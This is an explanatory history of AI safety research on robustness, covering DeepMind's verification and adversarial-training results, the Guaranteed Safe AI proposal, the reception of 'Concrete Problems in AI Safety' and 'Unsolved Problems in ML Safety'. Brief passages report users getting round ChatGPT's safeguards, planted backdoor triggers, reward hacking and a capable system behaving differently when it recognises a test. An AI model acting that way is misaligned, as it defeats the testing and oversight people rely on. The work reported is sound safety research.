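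Many useful properties do not have this form. A network that predicts the swing of an undriven pendulum should never predict that the pendulum's energy will increase. But the energy depends on the square of the speed, so this rule is not a limit on a weighted sum. Kohli and colleagues credited Chongli Qin, another member of the group, with extending proof to specifications beyond adversarial robustness in 2018. They also wanted to train networks to satisfy physical laws, as well as proving that the networks did.

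These examples bring the work closer to what Russell and colleagues meant by verification in 2015, but the properties being verified are still properties of a network's inputs and outputs. A proof that predicted energy never increases does not show that the predictions are accurate, since a network that always predicted a motionless pendulum would pass.

### The turn to scale and data

DeepMind's later work on CIFAR-10 went back to adversarial training. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) noted that methods with guarantees did not yet match the robustness of adversarial training in tests. They trained more than 150 networks to find out which choices mattered. They measured accuracy under attack with a limit of 8/255, except when testing how well the findings generalised.

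No single change made much difference. DeepMind's basic network classified 50.8% of photographs correctly under attack. TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary accuracy against stability, added 1.1 percentage points. Averaging the weights during training added 1.4 points, and replacing the ReLU with a smoother function added 0.8. Larger networks also helped. A network with 267 million weights that combined all of these changes classified 57.2% of photographs correctly under attack, compared with the previous best of 53.7%, and 85.3% of unaltered photographs.

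Extra data helped more. The researchers added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a large collection of small images and used an ordinary classifier to label them. Accuracy under attack rose to 65.9%, compared with a previous best of 59.5% for methods that used extra data. But the added pictures had to resemble those in CIFAR-10. In one comparison, going from 200,000 extra pictures to 500,000 raised accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1%, but a million gave only 58.9%, probably because the later additions were less relevant.

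The study also showed that testing with weak attacks could still overstate a network's robustness. One network classified 71.1% of photographs correctly under a 20-step gradient attack but only 60.6% under a stronger combination of attacks. DeepMind used the stronger combination for its final figures.

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) asked whether researchers could get similar gains without collecting more images. The main obstacle was robust overfitting. Late in adversarial training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones, as if the network were memorising how to resist attacks on particular images.

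One remedy was CutMix, which replaces part of a picture with a patch from another. Earlier studies had found that such tricks did not help adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that they did if the network's weights were also averaged during training. Averaging works best when the successive versions of a network are all good, and CutMix prevented the late decline. Another remedy was to generate a million new pictures with a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into images. The model had learned only from the 50,000 original training pictures, so the method used no outside data. The figures below are for the largest network:

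| Training pictures | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 86.0% | 57.2% |
| Original pictures with CutMix | 87.3% | 60.1% |
| Original and generated pictures | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Original and generated pictures with CutMix | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Original and 500,000 outside pictures | 90.5% | 65.9% |
| Original and 500,000 outside pictures with CutMix | 92.2% | 66.6% |

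Generated pictures therefore provided most of the benefit of pictures from outside datasets. Training on generated pictures alone even worked better than training on the originals alone. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed this to the generated pictures being more varied than those altered with CutMix, which still closely resemble their originals.

Even the best of these networks misclassified a third of the photographs under attack, although a change of 8/255 per pixel is barely visible and there were only ten labels to choose from. With a hundred labels, Gowal and colleagues' best network in 2020 was 36.9% accurate under attack. These figures are not proven, so a better attack could lower the 66.6%, but no attack could lower the 32% that the interval method had guaranteed in 2018. An engineer choosing between the two networks would have to weigh much higher accuracy against a guarantee that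 covers a third of the images.

The researchers split the March 2021 paper in two for that year's NeurIPS conference and improved its CIFAR-10 results. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) covered CutMix and similar methods, and a companion paper covered generated images. Both continued the work on adversarial training, and neither provided proofs. DeepMind also released the code for interval training and the adversarially trained networks, in keeping with the 2019 programme's call for public tools.

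### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) returned to proof, this time as an approach to AI safety as a whole. It argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. None of its 17 authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation, but several had worked on the same questions before, including Russell and Tegmark, from the 2015 research priorities; Szegedy, from the first paper on adversarial examples; Seshia; and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex.

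Their case against relying on tests resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is practically impossible to find by testing. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently. Finally, relying on a test means assuming that later conditions will resemble those of the test, but the system itself may change them. For instance, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

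The proposed guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. For a warehouse robot, the world model might describe how the robot moves and how fast people walk. The specification might be that the robot hits someone less than once in a million hours, and the verifier would have to show that this follows from the model.

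The world model is the main addition to DeepMind's work. Gowal and colleagues could prove that a picture's label would not change, but could not express what would happen to a pedestrian if it did. A guarantee about effects in the world is much more useful, but it depends on the world model being right. If the model assumes that nobody in a warehouse moves faster than a brisk walk, the proof does not cover a worker who runs.

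Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to include every relevant effect and, where possible, to allow for more than can really happen. This creates the same difficulty as intervals that are too wide, because no useful robot will satisfy the specification if the model allows people to appear anywhere at any speed. But if the model allows too little, the proof will not cover some real accidents.

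It is also unclear whether a verifier could handle a large neural network. Language models have billions of weights, far more than any network in the 2018 study. Dalrymple and colleagues think systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems without them. DeepMind's results on CIFAR-10 are evidence against this, since the provable network made about three times as many ordinary errors as an unprotected one. Researchers are still developing exact methods, and in 2026 they extended Reluplex to convolutional networks, but image classifiers are a long way from systems that can act on their own in the world.

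The proposal leaves a way round this problem, because the guarantee applies to the whole system, including ordinary software and hardware. A simple verified guard, like those that Seshia and colleagues and Bloomfield and Rushby favoured, could stop the warehouse robot when someone comes near, although it would still need a reliable way to detect people.

The specification may be the hardest part. To use "never harm a human" as a specification, researchers would have to formally define harm and what it means to cause it, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to define in general. They suggest using several specifications, or learning them. Kohli and colleagues had also hoped in 2019 that systems could learn specifications from people's feedback. But a learned specification, like a learned reward, can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A verifier could then correctly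 prove that a robot never causes harm as the specification defines it, even though the definition leaves out an injury nobody had thought to include.

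## How researchers took up the agenda in papers and workshops

DeepMind and OpenAI had groups assigned to these problems, but many researchers elsewhere doubted that AI safety was a subject for them. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher then at Baidu, had compared worrying about very advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn (2016), who worked for the Future of Life Institute, recalled in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* that speakers at four White House symposia on AI that summer insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Conn noticed that when they described their own research, they often brought up control, transparency and bias, which would matter for advanced systems too.

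### Google's announcement and the first reactions

Google announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on 22 June 2016. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion of the risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that researchers needed to ground such concerns in real machine learning. He called the paper's five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems", and added that machine-learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of them.

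Amodei put more weight on present-day problems. By August he had moved to OpenAI, and he discussed the paper with Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in the conversation that Conn published. He traced his interest in safety to failures he had seen in existing systems, such as speech recognisers' trouble with accents and noise. Google's photo software had also labelled Black people as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training data that showed mostly white people. He thought the software should have detected that the pictures were unlike its training data and labelled them cautiously.

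Both examples are cases of distributional shift, which was probably the easiest of the five problems to demonstrate in products people already used. To illustrate side effects, by contrast, the paper had to use an imaginary robot and a vase.

Amodei had two reasons for writing the paper. Existing research was scattered across largely unrelated literatures, and much of it predated recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about machines more intelligent than people. He found them thought-provoking but wanted to start from systems that engineers were building or would soon build, because researchers could test ideas on those.

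Amodei told Baum that the response had been better than he expected. The press had presented the paper as the work of serious engineers rather than as a warning about killer robots. Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had objected mainly to vagueness, and that they were happier with problems someone could write a paper about. People worried about long-term risks also approved, and could see their own concerns in the paper, especially in side effects and reward hacking.

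Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper after two months, so his account is better evidence of who praised it than of who disliked it. When Baum asked about opposition, Amodei said he had met nobody who thought such problems should be left alone. Baum suspected that indifference was the bigger obstacle. When he raised social questions as an engineer, his colleagues listened politely and told him to get back to work. Amodei had also heard researchers call safety somebody else's job, and he didn't mind as long as enough people did that job. He thought there had been too few a year earlier, but several people had since approached him at OpenAI.

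Amodei hoped that interesting results would draw people into the field, and that overcrowding would send some of them elsewhere. Baum replied that researchers do not always choose the topics that most need work, and that too many can crowd into a popular one. Toner and Acharya's paper count, described earlier, gives Baum's doubt some support, since one group of papers on adversarial examples was larger than all the research they found on reward learning.

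### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

On 23 June 2016, the day after Google's announcement, researchers met in New York for a workshop on reliability at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Such workshops are usually one-day meetings with invited speakers and short papers. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, had sent out the call for papers on 5 April, so the workshop was not a response to the paper.

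Steinhardt helped to organise at least six workshops on reliability, security or alignment between 2016 and 2018:

| Workshop | Date | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | June 2016 | Steinhardt, Tom Dietterich, Percy Liang, Andrew Critch, Jessica Taylor, Adrian Weller |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS | December 2016 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Weller, David Duvenaud, Steinhardt, Liang |
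| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | August 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller, Smitha Milli |
| Machine Learning and Computer Security, NIPS | December 2017 | Steinhardt, Nicolas Papernot, Bo Li, Chang Liu, Liang, Dawn Song |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS | December 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan |
| Security in Machine Learning, NeurIPS | 2018 | Papernot, Steinhardt, Matt Fredrikson, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Florian Tramèr |

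(NIPS, another of the main conferences, changed its name to NeurIPS in 2018.) Most of the workshop's organisers worked at universities, but Critch and Taylor came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied risks from very advanced AI. In 2016 it was unusual for MIRI researchers to organise a mainstream workshop with professors such as Dietterich and Liang.

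In the call for papers for the *ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, Steinhardt (2016) asked for work on robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Robustness meant coping with "novel or potentially adversarial inputs", including by recognising bad inputs and acting conservatively. Adaptation covered changes so large that the data in use do not overlap with the training data, where importance weighting fails. Monitoring concerned how people could judge whether a large system was still working and step in if it was not.

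Much of this matches the discussion of distributional shift in "Concrete Problems", unsurprisingly, since Steinhardt worked on both. The call's references to "robust and beneficial" systems and to agents facing "radically new contexts" use phrases that appeared earlier in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 priorities, whose accompanying letter Steinhardt had signed. Unlike "Concrete Problems", which discussed unfamiliar and adversarial inputs in different places, the call put them under a single heading, as DeepMind's researchers would the following year.

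The second workshop took place in Barcelona on 9 December. Its organisers added a fourth aspect, awareness, meaning a system's ability to tell when conditions have changed or when its confidence has become unreliable. CSER, which co-sponsored the event, reported that it featured 29 papers in AI safety.

That description was generous, since several of the twelve talks listed in the workshop book of NIPS (2016) would have fitted just as well into a meeting on software engineering. Martin Zinkevich of Google presented rules for reliable machine learning. One talk offered a checklist for testing systems before release, and another introduced a debugger for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Jennifer Hill discussed a competition in causal inference. Mykel Kochenderfer described how a new collision avoidance system for aircraft was built and validated. Katz and colleagues would verify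 neural networks for the same kind of system a few months later.

Three of the twelve talks dealt directly with changed or hostile inputs. Ian Goodfellow spoke on adversarial examples and adversarial training. Anqi Liu presented a method for covariate shift that used several views of the data. Yishay Mansour treated prediction from corrupted data as a game in which an adversary alters the input using one rule from a finite list and a predictor tries to give the right answer.

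In a simple invented example of Mansour's game, three sensors report whether a machine is too hot, and the adversary can make any one of them read "cool". A program that relies on one sensor fails when the adversary picks that sensor, but a program that raises the alarm when at least two sensors read "hot" succeeds whichever one the adversary picks. Mansour considered both an adversary who must choose the corruption in advance and one who sees the input first, as an attacker making an adversarial example does. For learned predictors, he showed that choosing the predictor with the fewest errors on corrupted inputs is a near-optimal strategy. Adversarial training follows the same principle, but an image has too many permitted changes to list.

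Only one talk, Anca Dragan's "Learning Reliable Objectives", was plainly about what a system should aim for. No title mentioned side effects, safe exploration or human oversight, although some posters may have covered them. So in its first year, the workshop series mostly brought together people who already worked on robustness, security or dependable software.

The third workshop, in Sydney in August 2017, kept robustness, awareness and adaptation as its themes. According to ICML (2017), its organisers now wanted contributors to consider each in light of the "complex human factors" that affect whether people can use and monitor a system properly. They hoped to attract researchers from cognitive science and game theory as well as security.

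### Separate workshops for security and alignment

In December 2017, NIPS in Long Beach held separate workshops on security and alignment on successive days. The organisers of the security workshop thought that a science of security for machine learning had proved elusive, according to NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security*. Conventional computer security relies on well-defined models of what an attacker can do, but learned systems are open to many kinds of attack, their data are hard to trace to a source, and nobody had a suitable formal definition of security for them. The organisers accepted white papers and strategic analyses as well as technical work, and the reviewers included Nicholas Carlini, according to the *Call for Papers* (2017).

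The *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* workshop, held at NIPS the following day, had three themes: how a system can learn complex rewards that reflect people's preferences; reliability, including robustness to distributional shift and adversarial data; and how to deal with the limited knowledge and rationality of both machines and their users. The organisers thus treated robustness as one part of alignment, and they listed adversarial training among its methods.

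Sorting the talks by their titles gives a rough idea of how the subjects had separated:

| Subject of talk | Reliable Machine Learning, 2016 | Security, 2017 | Aligned AI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or hostile data, including proofs about networks | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Objectives, oversight and interruption | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Engineering practice and software faults | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Other subjects | 4 | 6 | 0 |
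| Total | 12 | 12 | 10 |

The numbers are small, and organisers choose invited speakers to suit a theme, so the table reflects the organisers' view of the field as much as what researchers were submitting. Still, talks about objectives rose from one in twelve at the 2016 meeting to most of those at Aligned AI. Paul Christiano spoke on learning from human feedback and Jan Leike on learning reward functions. William Saunders and Eric Langlois presented reinforcement learning with limited supervision, which is close to the problem that "Concrete Problems" calls scalable oversight.

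At the security workshop, half of the talks concerned hostile data or proofs. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong won the prize for best defence paper with a method for training provably robust networks, and DeepMind's researchers later compared interval training with this line of work. BadNets, which showed how a supplier could plant a hidden weakness in a trained network, won the prize for best attack paper. Clark Barrett spoke on verification. Some other speakers used machine learning to catch intruders or malicious software, as the Future of Life Institute had proposed in 2015, and Allan Dafoe talked about international security. None of the titles mentioned an AI system's objectives.

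Goodfellow spoke at both. On the Friday he discussed defences against adversarial examples, and on the Saturday he explained to the alignment researchers why the subject should matter to them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on the conference, summarised his argument. Like Amodei and colleagues in 2016, he warned that an agent maximising a learned reward may find adversarial examples without an attacker. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it.

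Goodfellow went further, arguing that it would not be enough protection for an agent to act cautiously when it is unsure what people want. An adversarial example can make a model arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer, and the agent would then have no reason to be cautious.

His point bears directly on a method that Hadfield-Menell, one of the workshop's organisers, presented with colleagues at the same conference. In inverse reward design, an agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and assumes only that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose a robot trains where there is grass and dirt but no lava. The designer's true reward for stepping on lava could be −10, 0 or +10, since all three would have produced the same behaviour in training. When the robot meets lava, it treats all three as possible, plans for the worst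 case of −10, and keeps away.

This approach handles distributional shift through the agent's objective rather than its perception. The Future of Life Institute found the results encouraging in its report, but noted that they came from toy environments and that such an agent might avoid everything new, gold as well as lava. Goodfellow's objection points to another weakness. If somebody disguises the lava so that the robot's vision system confidently classifies it as grass, the robot will have no reason to be uncertain.

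The institute's report also singled out a talk by Gillian Hadfield, who compared objectives for machines to contracts between people. No contract covers every contingency, and the parties have an incentive to exploit the gaps, much as an agent exploits a faulty reward. The report's author thought the problem was harder for machines, because people who write a contract share a lot of common sense.

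Robustness and alignment researchers listened to one another at the two workshops of 2017, but their programmes do not show whether they went on to work together. The *Deep Safety* report described Aligned AI as a more long-term version of the earlier reliability workshops. Its author's general impression was that near-term safety had become mainstream at the conference, while long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

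### Workshops in 2018 and 2019

The security workshop had a successor in 2018. According to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, the organisers wanted to cover poisoned training data and the theft of models as well as adversarial examples. They partly blamed these weaknesses on the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, which is reasonable only when there is no attacker. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that also supported research on risks from advanced AI, sponsored the workshop and paid for a best-paper prize and travel (NeurIPS, 2018). This suggests that people concerned about long-term risks considered security research worth supporting, but it does not show that the researchers who attended shared those concerns.

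The 2019 workshop that Krakovna reported on at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, used DeepMind's three-part division, so researchers on adversarial examples shared a programme with those studying side effects, fairness and interpretability. The 2019 ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning had a narrower scope. Its organisers wanted learning algorithms that can cope with changes in the input data or detect unfamiliar examples, better estimates of a network's confidence, resistance to adversarial and accidental corruption, and applications such as self-driving cars and medical imaging.

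Most of the topics at the specialist ICML workshop in 2019 had already appeared in "Concrete Problems", in which Amodei and colleagues asked for models that perform well on new data and signal when they do not. But none of the workshop's four topics concerned what a system should aim for, and researchers could contribute without taking any view on AI safety. This helped recruitment but makes it hard to tell how much of the work was influenced by a safety agenda.

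### The five problems in a survey of research on advanced AI

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) of the Australian National University surveyed a different part of the field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Everitt and colleagues compared the problems studied by nine research programmes, six of which had published agendas or lists of problems. For the other three, including their own university's, they inferred an agenda from recent papers.

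Five of the 48 entries in the comparison plainly concern unfamiliar or hostile inputs: distributional shift in both "Concrete Problems" and DeepMind's gridworlds, adversaries in the gridworlds, and "adversarial learning" and "robust decisions" in a 2017 agenda from Berkeley. Under a looser definition, four more might count, such as security and verification from the 2015 priorities. Robustness therefore makes up about 10% to 19% of the entries.

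Matching the entries by meaning also shows which of the five problems from "Concrete Problems" other programmes were studying:

| Problem in "Concrete Problems" | Similar entries in other programmes |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | DeepMind; Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; MIRI, as "impact measures" |
| Reward hacking | DeepMind, as "reward gaming"; Australian National University and Future of Humanity Institute, as corruption of rewards or data |
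| Scalable oversight | MIRI, as "informed oversight" |
| Safe exploration | DeepMind; Future of Humanity Institute |
| Distributional shift | DeepMind |

MIRI's list comes from an agenda that Taylor and others wrote in 2016, the same year as "Concrete Problems", so the similar entries don't prove that one influenced the other. Both may have reflected the same discussions.

Everitt and colleagues put distributional shift and safe exploration under "safe learning" and adversarial inputs under "security", and did not use robustness as a category. They used "reliability" to mean that an agent keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. The organisers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild used the word differently.

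Their review of solutions focused even more on objectives. It covered eight topics under the specification of values, from learning rewards to moral theory, while adversarial examples and Reluplex together got two short paragraphs. The passage on safe learning described only ways of exploring more safely, and no method for distributional shift. An ordinary agent of the time would make something like a million fatal mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, while it learned. In one method, Saunders and colleagues had a person label an agent's catastrophic actions, trained a network to recognise them, and used it to block any action it rated too dangerous. This prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

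Distributional shift did come up in their discussion of learned rewards, as a reason to keep collecting feedback after an agent starts work.

Toner and Acharya counted more papers on robustness than on reward learning, nearly the opposite of what Everitt and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Everitt and colleagues collected references on the safety of systems that did not exist yet, while Toner and Acharya searched AI research as a whole. Robustness was a small part of the writing by people worried about AGI, even though it made up much of the machine-learning research that could be called safety work.

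### Work the paper prompted and work already under way

DeepMind's gridworlds are some of the better evidence that "Concrete Problems" influenced what researchers studied. Within eighteen months of the paper, Leike and colleagues had built environments for four of its five problems, all except scalable oversight. Amodei and his coauthors also pursued the agenda themselves. He had told Baum that they intended to follow the paper with others on real systems, and one of the first major results was Christiano's work on learning from human feedback, which addressed oversight and objectives rather than robustness.

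It is harder to claim that the agenda prompted research on robustness, because researchers already knew about adversarial examples and adversarial training before 2016. Statisticians had studied covariate shift for years, so Amodei and colleagues could cite a lot of their work. Verification of networks for aircraft grew out of aviation, and Steinhardt was collecting papers on unfamiliar inputs before the agenda came out. Olah conceded in his announcement that most of the problems were not new.

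The paper may still have changed how researchers described such work and persuaded some of them to choose it. Amodei's account of people approaching him at OpenAI supports this, but he gave no numbers. The workshops are weaker evidence than they seem, because an author of the agenda helped run so many of them. They show that he organised energetically around its ideas and that others were willing to join him, but not that the paper brought them.

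The growth of robustness research as a whole is an even poorer measure. About 70% of the papers in Toner and Acharya's robustness groups were in the group on adversarial examples, a subject that was not one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems."

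## Robustness in the four-part agenda of 2021

John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, two of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", helped write a successor in 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (ML stands for machine learning). Their coauthors were Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain and Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley. Hendrycks had started collecting ideas for the paper five years earlier. He thought a version written in autumn 2020 would have been far more confused, because he and his colleagues took about a year to adjust to GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors.

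### Twelve problems in four parts

| Part | Aim | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand hazards | Rare and extreme events; adversaries |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Detecting anomalies; honest and well-calibrated outputs; hidden functions |
| Alignment | Reduce hazards in the model itself | Learning values; acting on them; gaming of imperfect objectives; clarifying values; unintended consequences |
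| Systemic safety | Reduce hazards in the model's surroundings | Cybersecurity; better decisions by political leaders |

In October 2021, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) described alignment as "steering ML systems" and called the fourth part of its agenda "External Safety". The final version describes alignment as "reducing inherent model hazards" and calls the fourth part systemic safety. The revision described all four parts in terms from safety engineering, where a hazard is anything that could cause harm.

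An appendix explains the parts with a wet floor. Hendrycks and a co-author later put the same idea as a formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Suppose a warehouse floor is wet on one day in ten, 50 people cross it each day, and each has a 2% chance of slipping when it is wet. That makes an average of 0.1 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.1 falls a day. A fan that dries the floor reduces the hazard, as systemic safety does. A warning sign reduces exposure, as monitoring does. Non-slip shoes reduce vulnerability, as robustness does. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the falls, and halving all three cuts them to an eighth. The formula works less well if the factors affect one another, for example if people in non-slip shoes stop walking around the puddle.

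### Rare and extreme events

The robustness part begins with tail risks and Black Swans, a term the writer Nassim Taleb popularised for unexpected events with enormous effects.

Such events matter most when losses have a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but large enough to make up much of the total. Height is not long-tailed, so adding the tallest person ever recorded to a group of 999 adults raises the average by only about a millimetre. But suppose 999 accidents with delivery robots cost €1,000 each, and in the thousandth a robot starts a warehouse fire that costs €5 million. The fire costs five times as much as all the earlier accidents combined and raises the average loss from €1,000 to about €6,000.

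A simple long-tailed distribution, for losses of at least €1,000, is

share of accidents that cost more than x euros = 1,000 / x

If every accident costs at least €1,000 and accidents that cost ten times as much are ten times as rare, one accident in ten costs more than €10,000 and one in a thousand more than €1 million. Accidents between €100,000 and €1 million then add as much to the expected loss as those between €1,000 and €10,000. If no accident can cost more than €1 billion, an engineer who eliminates every accident below €100,000 prevents 99% of accidents but only about a third of the expected losses.

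Machine-learning researchers also use "long tail" for the huge number of situations that are each unusual. Hendrycks illustrated it with road scenes such as an ambulance in front of a green light, the reflection of a pedestrian, a group of people in costume, and someone partly hidden by a board on their back. If there are 10,000 kinds of strange scene and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles, it meets a strange scene every 1,000 miles on average. Fixing a hundred of these kinds solves 1% of the problem. Stop signs have a long tail too, because they can appear in unusual places, such as printed on a shirt, where a car should disregard them.

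A wide variety of unusual situations makes failures frequent, but it does not make them severe. A self-driving car that cannot identify people in costume may simply stop. The agenda's argument relies on both senses of "long tail", the variety of unusual situations and the severity of rare failures, but its evidence is stronger for variety.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the Flash Crash of 2010 as its main example of an extreme loss. Automated trading programs overreacted to unusual prices and to one another, and about a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes, though most of it returned the same day. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify a shock very quickly, but it gives little evidence about learned models in particular, since most of the programs were not neural networks.

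In 2022 Hendrycks and his co-author noted that Tesla had collected petabytes of driving data and still had not solved self-driving. They took this as evidence that more data and higher ordinary accuracy would not be enough to make models robust. They also noted that no model was yet as robust as a person, even on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted new benchmarks that would test systems to the point of failure, including in situations that people also find hard. They preferred tests that greatly reduce accuracy to tests of mild changes. Existing benchmarks, one of which Hendrycks had helped to build, mostly added blur, snow and similar corruption to photographs or used pictures from new places. Carmakers were already simulating strange road scenes, and they proposed doing the same in other fields. They also proposed simulated worlds in which a sudden shock permanently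 changes the environment, or in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as in the Flash Crash.

Another proposal was to test for competent errors, such as when a digital assistant knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. Researchers later treated many such cases as goal misgeneralisation, and some argued that it is an alignment problem.

These benchmarks would have two weaknesses as measures of tail risk. First, designers can include only events they have imagined, which excludes true Black Swans. Simulated shocks and feedback loops help a little, because a system might learn to cope with a kind of disruption without having seen the particular case. Second, an accuracy score counts every mistake equally, so a model that misreads a hundred shop signs scores worse than one that misreads a single stop sign, even though the stop sign error could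 be more dangerous.

### Adversaries without small limits

The other half of the robustness part concerns adversaries. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that attacks were still ahead of defences, citing, among other evidence, Carlini's work on attacks tailored to particular defences. They accepted that the usual simplification, a small limit on pixel changes, had helped research, but they didn't want researchers to concentrate so heavily on it.

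Two of their examples show why the limit is unrealistic. Malicious software only has to run and escape detection, so a criminal has no reason to make it almost identical to a harmless program. Someone uploading a copyrighted picture can rotate it or distort it in a new way, and may not care if people notice. The agenda therefore called for work on attacks that people can see, and on attacks whose type the defender does not know in advance. OpenAI's 2019 test of robustness to unforeseen attacks, which Hendrycks and Steinhardt helped write, was a start on this work.

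*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also recommends studying attackers who know less about the model. Many of the strongest attacks use a model's gradients, which requires full access to it. If a company keeps its model private, an attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Finding an attack by trial and error may then take thousands of nearly identical queries, which the company can detect and respond to by blocking the account. This would not stop an attacker who builds adversarial examples on a different model and relies on them to transfer, because that requires no trial queries. But monitoring queries might make defence practical in some cases where resisting an attacker with full access is hopeless.

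Defenders may also have more options. A car with several cameras could check for inconsistencies between them, a safeguard similar to one the Future of Life Institute's longer survey suggested in 2015. A defence might also change during use, instead of staying fixed while attackers study it. Other suggestions, such as better adversarial training, more varied data and proofs of robustness, continued existing work.

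Hendrycks and his coauthors hoped that work on robustness to adversaries and to rare events might eventually merge, because a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do may also handle rare events better. They thought robustness to rare events could also help against adversaries, who could wait for an unusual event and attack then. Hendrycks regarded robustness to rare events as a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness. OpenAI's findings in 2019 are a reason to doubt that robustness carries over this way, because training against one kind of image change did not reliably help even with another kind.

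Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledged other weaknesses. Adversarial training on images still greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and little of what researchers had learned from images seemed to carry over to text. They defended the focus on images, arguing that attacks were strongest there and that more intelligent models would bring stronger attacks in other domains.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" rates robustness as less important than monitoring. Its appendix gives each problem one to three points for importance, neglect and tractability. Both robustness problems get two points for importance, while all three monitoring problems get three. Adversarial robustness gets only one point for neglect because it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, though the paper describes unforeseen attacks as fairly neglected. In their later ratings, Hendrycks and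 his co-author give adversarial robustness three points for importance and still only one for neglect.

### What moved after 2016

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two agendas and finds that the earlier one focuses more directly on alignment and robustness, while the later one also covers monitoring and the wider system. Much of the difference comes from moving old problems:

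| Subject | Place in 2016 | Place in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Performing well on unfamiliar data | Distributional shift | Robustness |
| Noticing that one performs badly | Distributional shift | Monitoring |
| Attacks on a model's inputs | Security, a related topic | Robustness |
| Agents that exploit errors in a learned reward | Reward hacking | Alignment, with help from robustness |
| Side effects | Separate problem | Alignment |
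| Break-ins through ordinary software | Security, a related topic | Systemic safety |

Amodei and colleagues had treated performing well on new data and signalling failure as a single problem, but the 2021 agenda put them in different parts. This division matched how researchers worked, since detecting unfamiliar inputs, for which Hendrycks had co-written the 2016 baseline, now had its own methods and benchmarks. The two are harder to separate in a finished system. A car that recognises unfamiliar fog and pulls over withstands the hazard by detecting it. Even the robustness part of the agenda suggests that models give low confidence to unusual adversarial inputs, which is a form of detection.

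The agenda treats adversaries as a separate topic, but it does not class every attack as a robustness problem. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model during training so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Hendrycks gives the example of a face recogniser that lets anyone into a building who wears a particular pair of glasses. The agenda puts backdoors under monitoring because its main proposal for dealing with them is to inspect models for hidden functions. The same glasses would be a robustness problem if the attacker had found them by searching for a weakness in a model that nobody had tampered with.

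The agenda also covered the security of surrounding systems, since an attacker who can break into the computer that runs a model does not need adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using machine learning to detect intruders, analyse malicious programs and repair insecure code, and they asked researchers to keep to clearly defensive techniques. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 priorities had included similar uses of machine learning, so in this respect the agenda returned to an older, broader idea of safety.

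### What the authors held back

In the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that "Unsolved Problems" was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.

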